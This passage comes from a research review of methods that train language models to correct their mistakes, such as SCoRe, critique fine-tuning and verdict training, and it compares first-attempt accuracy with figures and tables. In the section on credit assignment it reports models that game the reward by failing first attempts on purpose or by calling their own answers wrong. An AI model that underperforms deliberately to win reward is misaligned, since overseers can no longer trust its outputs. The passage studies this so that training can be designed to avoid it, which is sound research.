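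All these experiments either used corrections in place of ordinary solutions or did not compare the two. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead examines whether corrections add anything to a training set that already has plenty of correct solutions.

They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the first wrong step, explain the mistake and correct the solution from there. They dropped any correction that ended in the wrong answer. They checked 50 corrections by hand and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. For GSM8K, this gave about 12,500 corrections, which they mixed with about 32,400 ordinary solutions. In the correction examples, the model read the question and the wrong solution and learned to write the explanation and the corrected steps. This combines placements (a) and (d), and the ordinary solutions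 also train the model to answer directly.

At test time the models saw only the question and wrote one answer, so every score is first-attempt accuracy. Fine-tuning on corrections raised this accuracy in all 25 combinations of five Llama-family models and five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 points and by 1.7 on average. For Llama-2-70B, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH.

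Two controls make this the best evidence that corrections contain something ordinary solutions lack:

- An and colleagues extracted the corrected solution from each correction and added it to the training set as an ordinary solution. The control model then had the same number of examples, on the same questions, with GPT-4's right answers but without the mistakes and explanations. Training on the full corrections still gave higher GSM8K scores for four of the five models. The exception was the smallest, Llama-2-7B.
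- Corrections are longer than solutions, so the researchers also matched the amount of training text by adding more ordinary solutions to the control. Llama-2-70B scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without, and Llama-2-13B scored 65.7% and 64.2%.

Adding further ordinary solutions raised the 70B model's score only to 82.2%. An and colleagues think additional solutions to the same questions had become redundant, which would explain why a different kind of example could still help.

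A gap of 1.4 points is about 18 problems on GSM8K, so it should be treated with some caution. An and colleagues saved 20 versions of each model during training and reported the best score on both sides of the comparison. Averaging the best three versions gives nearly the same differences in the main comparison, so this selection probably doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4's explanations also provide extra teaching from a much stronger model, which the controls lack. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed either the explanations or the corrected solutions. Removing only the statement of which step was wrong had less effect.

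The researchers also compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned models assigned to wrong and right solutions. The gap was larger in models trained on corrections, even when the solutions came directly after the question. This fits the idea that exposure to mistakes makes them less likely in first answers, although the researchers tested this on their own correction data instead of new mistakes.

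### Corrections from the start of training

Ye and colleagues went further and put corrections into the pretraining data. In the experiment described earlier, models trained on inserted errors and their corrections averaged up to 97.5%, compared with 91.8% for a control trained on the same amount of error-free text.

The gain came from problems longer than those in training, since the control was already right 99 to 100% of the time on the rest. In one set, where training problems needed at most 15 operations, accuracy on the hardest test problems, which needed 23, rose from 77.7% to 93.6%. So corrections helped the models extend a method they had already mastered to longer problems, rather than learn a new method.

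Extra tries alone do not explain the gain from training on corrections. Ye and colleagues gave the model trained on error-free solutions a detector that was 99% accurate at spotting wrong steps. Whenever the detector found one, the model deleted the step and wrote another, up to ten times per problem. Accuracy on the same hard problems rose only from about 78% to 80%. Keeping up to 32 partial solutions and continuing the most probable ones did not noticeably help. Training on corrections must therefore have changed what the model writes before an error, after one, or both. The model makes its corrections within one reply, so the experiment measures the first attempt as a whole and cannot show which.

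At a 10% error rate, the inserted errors didn't need to be realistic. In another version, the researchers took a step from later in the correct solution and presented it as a mistake, although it was sometimes valid at that point. This kind of data is easy to make because nobody has to understand the solution. Average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% from genuine errors at the same rate. But at a 50% rate, the fake errors lowered accuracy to 74.6%, far below the error-free control.

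### How much of the model has to change

Ye and colleagues had much less success adding corrections later. As the previous section described, LoRA brought little or no benefit, and training all the weights worked but doubled the total amount of training. A model trained on corrections for that same total did no worse than the fully fine-tuned one. That comparison doesn't show how much a second round of training on error-free problems would have helped.

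An and colleagues saw something similar on a real task. They got their small gains with a compressed form of LoRA, which they used for most of their runs. When they used GPT-4 to create many more questions and corrections for MATH, models kept improving if all their weights were trained, and Llama-2-70B reached 29.3%. Models trained with LoRA improved only slightly.

A recent audit of self-distillation, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), also suggests that models can learn to predict corrections without getting better at making them. In a pilot experiment, Qiu and Agarwal trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on verified corrections and compared them with the same models after plain self-distillation. The models trained on corrections got better at predicting them, but none recovered more often when continuing freely from a partial solution containing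 an error. Starting from the question alone, some scored slightly higher than plain self-distillation, but larger amounts of correction data could lower accuracy on wider tests. Qiu and Agarwal used LoRA in their main setup, so their result agrees with Ye and colleagues' warning, though it can't show that LoRA was the cause.

Models that have trained on ordinary text may not need to learn correction from nothing, however. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on answers that already contained an error. Simply adding the word "Wait" raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, from 56.7% to 90.2%. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored 90.8%. A single word can't teach a skill, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have been able to correct most of these errors and usually failed to start. Ye and colleagues' error-free models had never seen a correction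 of any kind, which may make fine-tuning look harder in their experiments than it is for a typical model. (Models that learn to revise while they reason raise further questions, which come later.)

### Would ordinary solutions have done as well?

Models would sometimes have done better with plain practice than with worked corrections, as in He and colleagues' test. On MATH, RISE tied with its single-turn control. Most of the other gains, including the 20 points for Llama-3-8B and nearly 10 for Phi3-mini, were measured without a control, and plain practice is the obvious alternative explanation for them.

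Training on corrections beat training on ordinary solutions in three cases. When An and colleagues added explained corrections to a large set of solutions, the margin was about 1.5 points. When Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, the margin grew with the rate of genuine errors, from about 1.5 points at a 5% rate to about 6 at 50%. The third case, RISE, had a margin of ten points on GSM8K, but its control was weak. An and colleagues got 52.6% on the same test with a Llama-2-7B model trained only on ordinary solutions, far above RISE's 37.3%. Their training set was much richer in correct solutions, which evidently mattered more for a model at that level than whether the examples contained mistakes.

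Corrections therefore seem to have a real but modest advantage, mainly when a model has already trained on enough ordinary solutions that more would add little. They have worked better when they include an explanation or when training updates all of the model's weights. Pairs of wrong and right answers without an explanation, the easiest kind to produce, changed Gemini's first-attempt scores by −0.2 to +2.4 points.

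## Does reinforcement learning over two attempts improve the first one?

In reinforcement learning, the model always revises an answer it has just written, so the mistakes used for training can't go out of date as they did in Pair-SFT. The model attempts a question, gets the attempt back with a request to check it, and tries again. It isn't given worked corrections, so it has to find successful revisions itself.

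Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning over two attempts, and it improved both attempts on mathematics problems. But ordinary reinforcement learning with one attempt per question also improves first answers, so practice at revising may not have contributed to the gain at the first attempt.

### How SCoRe trains two attempts

The scores of the first and second attempts are r1 and r2, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The obvious reward is r2, or the sum of r1 and r2. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only r2, the model changed its answer less and less often during training, and the gap between the two attempts' scores did not grow. They point out that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its first attempt or by making that attempt as good as possible and leaving it unchanged.

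SCoRe's first stage removes the second option. It rewards r2 but adds a penalty that grows as the model's first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Because the penalty keeps first attempts nearly unchanged, the model can earn more reward only by revising better.

The second stage trains both attempts. The first earns r1, and the second earns r2 plus a bonus, α(r2 − r1). Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the second attempt these rewards:

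| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 |
| wrong | right | 11 |
| right | wrong | −10 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

They describe the bonus as a reward for progress, but its average effect is simpler than that. The second attempt's reward can be rewritten as

r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α)r2 − αr1.

By the time the model writes its second attempt, r1 is fixed, so the term −αr1 is the same for every possible revision and on average doesn't favour any of them. The rest of the reward is r2 multiplied by 11, so the bonus makes training put 11 times as much weight on getting the second attempt right. Correcting a wrong answer earns 11 points more than leaving it wrong, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns 11 points less than keeping it.

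### Where SCoRe's gain comes from

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and tested it on the same 500 problems as their fine-tuned models. Second-attempt accuracy rose by 23.0 points, which splits up as follows:

| | First attempt | Corrected | Spoiled | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| Contribution to the gain | +7.4 | +1.2 | +14.4 | +23.0 |

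Better first attempts account for about a third of SCoRe's 23.0-point gain in second-attempt accuracy. Revision accounts for the other 15.6 points, nearly all of it because the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. A model that repeated SCoRe's first attempts unchanged would score 60.0% at the second, so it would get 18.6 of the 23.0 points without correcting any mistakes.

The corrected share understates the improvement a little, because SCoRe left fewer wrong answers to correct. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from just under 10% before training. Its harm rate, the share of right answers it made wrong, changed much more, falling from 30% to about 2%.

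Revising also raised accuracy more than extra attempts did for the same number of answers. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

For code, by contrast, training improved only the revisions, which is the first of the three outcomes described at the start. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the MBPP exercises and tested it on HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The share of problems corrected on the second attempt nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

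The prompts may be part of the reason. During training, the first request came with three worked examples, but on HumanEval it came with none. The revision request was worded the same in both. If what a model learns is partly tied to the prompt, improvements in revision were more likely to carry over to HumanEval than improvements in first answers.

A smaller experiment used Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and gave it three attempts at each problem. The preparatory stages trained the later attempts while holding the earlier ones in place, and the final stage trained all three:

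| Accuracy on MATH | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After the preparatory stages | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| After the final stage | 23.0 | 24.0 |

The preparatory stages improved only revision. The final stage then raised first-attempt accuracy by six points, almost to the level that the third attempt had already reached, leaving little for revision to add. That stage rewards first attempts directly, and this reward alone could have produced the gain, so it doesn't show that the model moved its revising skill into its first answers. The improvement did not carry over to MathOdyssey, a much harder test, where first-attempt accuracy was 4.1% before training and 3.9% after it.

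### Comparison with single-turn training

Kumar and colleagues also trained a control on MATH with ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning. Its first attempts reached 61.8%, slightly above SCoRe's 60.0%, although revision then lowered its score to 59.4%. So a first-attempt gain as large as SCoRe's 7.4 points did not require practice at revising.

Other changes to SCoRe also had little effect on the first attempt. Removing the bonus left its accuracy at 60.0%, and removing the first stage lowered it to 59.2%. Second-attempt accuracy fell more, from 64.4% to 62.6% without the bonus and to 61.4% without the first stage.

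In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on three open models. They reimplemented SCoRe, whose code is not public, and compared it with single-turn training, plain two-attempt training and their own method, PAG. A model trained with PAG checks its first answer and revises it only if it decides the answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy at the first attempt and after any revision. The first two rows are for MATH500, the same 500 problems, and the Qwen2.5-7B row averages four mathematics tests.

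| Model | Untrained | Single-turn | Plain two-attempt | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.2 → 52.4 | 61.6 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 | 61.9 → 63.9 | 62.2 → 65.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7 → 32.8 | 34.7 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 34.8 → 37.4 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

Plain two-attempt training gave better first attempts than single-turn training for all three models, but only by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points. First attempts after SCoRe scored within 0.4 points of those after single-turn training on each model. PAG had the largest lead, 2.7 points on Llama, but it also trains the model to judge answers, so practice at revising may not be the cause.

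Jiang and colleagues averaged each score over 32 answers per problem, which removes most of the sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. They used the same training settings for every method, but under those settings a two-attempt model writes up to two scored solutions per problem, so it may simply have had more practice. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every method the same number of samples and updates, and in their comparison the single-turn model did better.

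Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, told the model when it was wrong instead of leaving it to judge its own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions, giving it a random number of attempts at each, from one to five, and telling it how many were left. With one attempt per question, it averaged 45.4% across five tests, compared with 43.5% for a single-turn control.

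That lead is less convincing when each test is considered separately. The multi-attempt model beat the single-turn model by 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 and by 65.0% to 55.0% on AMC 2023, but both are small competitions, and the two leads together come to about six problems. It trailed by 73.4% to 75.4% on MATH500, a difference of ten problems, and by 33.9% to 37.5% on OlympiadBench. If every problem counted equally, the single-turn model would be ahead. The benefit to revision is much clearer. When the models got a second try after a wrong answer, the multi-attempt model's average rose by about 7 points and the single-turn model's by about 1.

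The results were less favourable for a model that answers questions about images. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately with their own version of SCoRe and with single-turn GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of several answers to the same question. SCoRe's first attempts were worse on seven of eight tests. They averaged 51.8%, compared with 57.0% for GRPO and 55.4% for the untrained model. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, first-attempt accuracy fell from 54.3% to 39.4%.

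Even after revision, SCoRe averaged 54.3%, which is lower than the single-turn model's average on first answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that training in stages improves revision but makes first answers worse. That seems too general, since Jiang and colleagues' version of SCoRe didn't make first answers worse. The results could differ because of the models, the data or the details of either reimplementation.

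### Detailed critiques and the Binary Matrix exception

In all these experiments, the request to revise contained at most a statement that the answer was wrong. Song and colleagues gave their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, much more help. They trained it with GRPO, and when its first attempt was wrong, a far larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote a critique of up to 200 words. The critique identified likely mistakes, gave hints and ended by stating whether the attempt was correct. If the first attempt was right, the exchange ended after that attempt. For each kind of puzzle, they used 19,800 problems for training and 200 for testing.

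| Test (training set) | Untrained, first | Single-turn, first | Two-attempt, first | Two-attempt, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
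| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 13.3 |

Except on Binary Matrix, first attempts scored about the same after two-attempt training as after single-turn training. In creative writing, rated on a ten-point scale, two-attempt training scored lower on one test (6.41 against 6.83) and higher on the other (6.29 against 5.92). Second attempts scored much higher than first attempts, so the critiques clearly helped the model when it could read them, but it learned little from them that it could use without them.

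The two attempts can differ widely, as on Shortest Path, where the model has to find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues observed that the model with single-turn training got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. Always giving that answer earns a score equal to the share of puzzles that have no route. The two-attempt model's first attempts scored 38.4%, almost the same as the single-turn model's 38.5%, so it too may have been answering "infeasible" every time and looking for a route only after the critique told it that one existed.

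Binary Matrix needs a different explanation. In this puzzle, the model is given a small grid of ones and zeros and has to find the distance from every cell to the nearest zero. The untrained model solved about one puzzle in a thousand. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and with 256 first attempts in each training batch, a right one would appear only about once every four batches. The model could therefore go a long time without learning anything under either kind of training.

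A second attempt gives the model another chance to succeed by luck. Once it has found a procedure that works, it can use it on either attempt, which would explain why the two scores are so close, at 95.0% and 97.8%. The critique probably didn't provide the first success, because the untrained model's second attempts were also right only 0.1% of the time. If this is what happened, the exception reflects a lucky start to learning more than transfer from revision, and another single-turn run might get the same start. Two methods that Song and colleagues designed to improve first attempts, which later sections cover, both reached about 98%.

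### Rewarding only the second attempt

Most of the two-attempt methods also reward the first attempt directly, so the comparisons so far mix the effect of that reward with any transfer from training on the second attempt. A cleaner test of transfer is to reward only the second attempt and see whether the first improves.

Before designing SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues had a model write its own first attempts but used reinforcement learning to train it only on its second ones. Both attempts improved together, and the gap between them stayed about the same, although the researchers had expected it to widen. Since nothing rewarded the text of the first attempts, they must have improved through the weights that both attempts share.

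So much may have carried over because the prompt asked the model to rewrite its whole solution. A model that makes little use of its earlier answer is then just solving the problem again, so training on revisions would be practice at answering. The evidence is also limited because Kumar and colleagues report this result for accuracy on the training problems, not on new ones.

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on new problems. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes a picture of a chart and writes Python code to reproduce it. Before the second attempt, the model receives the chart its code produced, or an error message if the code didn't run. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one first attempt and then eight revisions of it. Training compares the eight revisions with each other and changes only how the model revises.

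The main measure is a score out of 100 for how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original. During this stage, the first attempt rose from 75.2 to 79.8 and the second from 73.5 to 82.6. The first attempt gained about half as much as the second, so k is about 0.5. This is close to the k of about 0.4 on AIME from fine-tuning on corrections alone by He and colleagues, though both estimates are rough.

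Some of this gain only restored an ability the model had recently lost. Before the reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on correct code for 160,000 charts, which raised its first-attempt score to 79.1. They then fine-tuned it on 7,000 two-attempt examples from a larger model so that it would stop just repeating itself. The code in those examples was less accurate, and the first-attempt score dropped to 75.2. Training on revisions alone brought the score back to roughly its earlier level, which may well be easier than teaching the model a new ability.

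Tang and colleagues then trained both attempts together. The finished model scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 on its second. A single-turn control with the same preparation scored 84.3 on its only attempt. Training on revision therefore did improve the first attempt, but practicing the first attempt directly was again at least as good.

Both tests let the first attempt change freely, but SCoRe's first stage restricts how much it can change. In the Gemma experiment, the part of that stage that trained second attempts raised them from 16.8% to 20.0% on MATH, while first attempts rose only from 16.8% to 17.6%. On Functional MATH, a variant of the same test, first attempts fell from 21.4% to 17.5%. Developers can therefore largely prevent revision training from improving first answers, and a method that does so will make it look as if such training never improves them.

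### Which attempt gets the credit

Whether two-attempt training helps or harms the first attempt also depends on how it assigns rewards. When a revision succeeds, the algorithm can reward either the revision alone or the whole exchange, including the earlier mistake. Rewarding the whole exchange can teach a model to make mistakes on purpose.

Take SCoRe's rewards again and add them up over both attempts:

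total = r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1).

Two right answers earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is 11 when α = 10. If the algorithm credited the total to both attempts, a model that could answer correctly the first time would earn more by getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it.

Failing first doesn't have to work every time to pay. Suppose that the model never spoils a right answer and corrects a wrong one with probability p. Failing first then earns p(1 + α) on average, which is more than 2 whenever

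p > 2/(1 + α).

For α = 10, the threshold is about 18%. SCoRe's model corrected only 14.5% of its genuine errors, but a deliberate error should be much easier to fix, because the model can already produce the right answer. If α is 1 or less, the threshold is at least 100%, so failing first never increases the reward.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt receives only r1, so a correct first attempt is always rewarded more than a wrong one, however large the bonus is. This fits the finding that first attempts scored 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

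Another trial passed 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, and the model still learned to leave its answers unchanged. But that trial used α = 1, so the first attempt earned 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 if both answers were right and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if only the second was right. The reward therefore didn't favor getting the first answer wrong on purpose. With α = 10, the first attempt would have earned 8.8 when only the second answer was right.

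PAG uses a similar bonus and also keeps the credit for each step separate. When Jiang and colleagues let credit pass back to earlier steps, the model ended up calling all its own answers wrong. Calling an answer wrong led to another attempt, and the rewards from that attempt were credited to the judgement even when it was mistaken.

Two experiments show the same problem in first attempts. In one version of their training, Tang and colleagues gave the whole exchange a single reward: the second attempt's score, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it beat the first. The first attempt's score didn't otherwise count. The model learned to earn the bonus by writing very poor first attempts. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus, and the first-attempt score fell from 81.8 to 66.7. Second attempts did not get worse, scoring 84.3. Because 87.5% of the charts improved between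 attempts, this model would have ranked as the best reviser if judged only on improvement.

When Tang and colleagues also counted half of the first attempt's score, first attempts recovered to 85.0, but the model then repeated its code unchanged more than half the time. They dropped this bonus for their finished model and relied on the separate first stage to teach revision.

Wang and colleagues found the same two failures with fixed rewards. When correcting a wrong answer earned more than being right twice, first-attempt accuracy collapsed, and when it earned less, the model barely learned to revise. Their method, AdaPO, favours correction on questions the model usually gets wrong and keeping the answer on questions it usually gets right. When it favours correction, it also strengthens the penalty for changing first attempts, which makes deliberate errors harder to learn.

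AdaPO averaged 57.6% on the first attempt and 60.2% on the second, while single-turn GRPO averaged 57.0% and 55.8%. AdaPO's advantage is again mostly in revision. Its small lead on the first attempt may not come from the rewards, because AdaPO also filters out questions that are too easy or too hard. Without the filter, its first attempts averaged 54.3%.

A reward can also be the same whether the model succeeds on the first attempt or a later one. Chung and colleagues use such a reward so that the model can explore early on without a penalty. Song and colleagues' objective has a similar effect. It adds up the rewards, but the exchange ends at the first right answer, so the total is 1 whether the model succeeds on the first or second attempt. If every attempt in the exchange is credited with that total, the model gets no extra reward for solving a problem on the first attempt when it can reliably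 solve it on the second. This might be why the first attempts in Song and colleagues' experiments stayed so far behind the second ones. Chung and colleagues' training did give the model an incentive to answer well at once, because for a fifth of the training questions the model was told that it had only one attempt.

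## Does learning to criticise or check answers improve first attempts?

Two-attempt training gives a model practice at both judging its first answer and writing a better one. Several groups have trained models only to judge, by producing a critique, a verdict or a reflection on an answer, and never reward the corrected answer. With supervised fine-tuning, this is placement (d), with loss −log π(c | x, y1). If first attempts still improve, practice at rewriting can't be the cause, unless the critique contains the rewritten answer.

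### Learning to write a stronger model's critiques

*Critique Fine-Tuning* used 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Many of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, ending with a verdict, and judged about 56% of them correct. The researchers then trained a model to write GPT-4o's critique when given the question and answer. At test time the model saw only a question and answered it directly, so the scores measure first-attempt accuracy.

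Three controls used 50,000 ordinary solutions each. The first used WebInstruct's original answers, the second used answers that GPT-4o had judged right, and the third used GPT-4o's own solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | Original answers | Answers judged right | GPT-4o's solutions | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
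| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because they use the same questions and teacher. Training on critiques beats training on solutions by 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points, more than the gain of about 1.5 points that An and colleagues got by adding corrections to ordinary solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a large part of the 6.7-point lead comes from one test, Minerva-Math, where accuracy was 42.3% with critiques and 25.7% with solutions. Without that test, the average lead would be 4.7 points.

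The controls may also be weak. Training on GPT-4o's solutions left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than no training, and training on the original answers lowered its score by 17 points. Training on solutions directly changes what the model writes when given only a question, so it can replace a good way of solving problems with a worse one. Training on critiques doesn't change those answers directly, and some of its lead probably comes from avoiding this damage. That can't explain the whole lead, since critique training also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score 11.2 points above that of the untrained version (although some models improve after almost any further training).

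The researchers found a similar conflict when they combined critiques with solutions. Adding 50,000 high-quality solutions from another dataset to the critiques lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 57.1% to 54.8%, and training on the critiques first and then the solutions lowered it to 51.6%. An and colleagues had found that corrections and solutions worked well together, but they used corrections to supplement a large set of solutions.

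Reinforcement learning is a stronger control, and critique training did not beat it. SimpleRL, a single-turn method applied to the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 50.9% on five tests, while critique training averaged 50.2%. Critique training took 8 GPU-hours and SimpleRL took 1,152, but the 8 hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write the critiques.

### Do the critiques contain the solutions?

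A critique that works out the right answer includes a solution, so a model that learns to write such critiques also practises solving problems. Some of GPT-4o's critiques are like this. In one published example, it checks the roots of a quadratic by redoing the whole calculation, but approves a wrong answer. In another, a student has written that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and the critique supplies the correct process, meiosis.

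The critiques therefore pass on some of GPT-4o's knowledge. So do its solutions, which means that this knowledge alone doesn't explain why critiques did better. The researchers varied three other things, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B each time:

- **The teacher.** Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 52.0%, down from 57.1%. The teacher's ability clearly matters. Even so, the weaker model's critiques did slightly better than GPT-4o's solutions, at 50.4%. There was no control with GPT-4o-mini's solutions.
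- **The source of the answers.** When GPT-4o criticised answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself instead of those from WebInstruct, the average was 55.1%. Seeing its own mistakes gave the model no advantage. This differs from training on corrections, where Kumar and colleagues found that a mismatch between old and new mistakes limited how well the model learned to revise.
- **Length.** Critiques about as long as ordinary solutions gave 55.2%, so extra training text accounts for little of the lead.

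The critiques didn't have to be very accurate either. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found faults in about 20%, including missed errors and objections to correct steps.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, removed the teacher. They worked with reasoning models, which think at length before they respond. Each model answered mathematics problems and then criticised its own answers, giving a refined solution where it found a fault. The researchers kept only critiques that reached the correct final answer, and trained the same model to write them. Because these critiques include full solutions, the method combines placements (d) and (a). The single-turn control used the same number of the model's own correct solutions. The averages cover three mathematics tests and one science test:

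| Model | Untrained | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions by 0.8 to 2.6 points for all four models. The two smallest hardly improved on their untrained versions with critique training, so their lead is mostly due to the solution-trained versions getting worse. The 7B model gained most and did best with 1,000 critiques that corrected a wrong answer and 500 that confirmed a right one, but it reached 60.8% with the 1,000 corrections alone.

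On AIME 2024, the 7B model's first attempts scored 60.2% whether it trained on its own critiques or on those of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model and a stronger critic. This is the best evidence that critiques can help when the only outside knowledge is the known answers used to filter them.

Learning to criticise can also make first attempts worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the original data from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, its AIME score fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the critiques being short, whereas the model had learned to reason at length. If they are right, the style of the critiques carried over to first answers even though no training example contained a first answer for the model to copy.

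### Training on verdicts alone

A verdict of right or wrong contains no solution to copy, although the Qwen2.5 models that Chen and colleagues trained only to judge their own solutions may have solved the problems again before giving one. The researchers balanced the training data, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and left out questions that the model always got wrong. Average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics tests was as follows:

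| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Trained on both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

At first sight, judging was as good a way of learning to solve problems as solving them. But this comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either group gained. The paper does give some untrained scores for the smallest model, in a separate experiment that took a majority vote over many answers:

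| Majority vote, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Training to solve raised these scores by two points at most, but single-turn training can do much better. Jiang and colleagues' single-turn control reached 61.6% on MATH500, while Chen and colleagues' model, which appears to be the same one, scored only 53.7% after training to solve. The two groups used different test settings, but Chen and colleagues' control looks weak, at least at this model size. Training to judge probably improved first attempts by two or three points, but a well-tuned single-turn control might have improved them more.

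The two versions of the 7B model had nearly equal average scores but differed widely on individual tests. The version trained to judge scored higher than the version trained to solve on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%), but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%) and AMC 2023 (59.7% against 65.3%). It also wrote much shorter answers, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with 4,458. Chen and colleagues think it had learned when checking was worthwhile and so wasted less text on pointless checks. A simpler possibility is that training to solve rewarded longer and longer reasoning, while training to judge did not reward longer solutions.

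Some evidence supports their explanation. The researchers collected partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the models to continue. The 7B model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes clearly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. Some of its better first attempts may therefore include corrections made before the reply ended.

Alternating between the two tasks worked most reliably. The model trained on solving for a block, then on judging the answers it had produced. This beat training only on solving by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the same number of training steps, although the judging blocks required extra computation. Mixing both tasks into every step did less well, with averages of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%.

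As reported earlier, training a model to solve problems did not reliably improve its ability to judge answers. For the 1.5B model, training to judge raised judging scores by 16.7 points, while training to solve raised them by almost nothing. For the largest model, training to judge added 5.0 points and training to solve added almost as much. The claim that learning to judge helps solving but not the reverse may therefore hold only for small models.

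Training models to imitate verdicts seems to have been less successful. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier method, VeriThinker, trained models to copy fixed-format verdicts on other models' answers. This made the trained models' solutions shorter but sometimes slightly less accurate.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write better reflections between two attempts at a task. When the first attempt fails, the model is told so, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection, so neither attempt is ever rewarded directly.

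One of the two tasks was function calling, in which a model has to choose a software tool for a user's request and fill in its settings exactly. The other was Countdown, a puzzle that gives three or four numbers and asks for an equation that reaches a target. The researchers trained four models on the first and six on the second. Average accuracy, in per cent:

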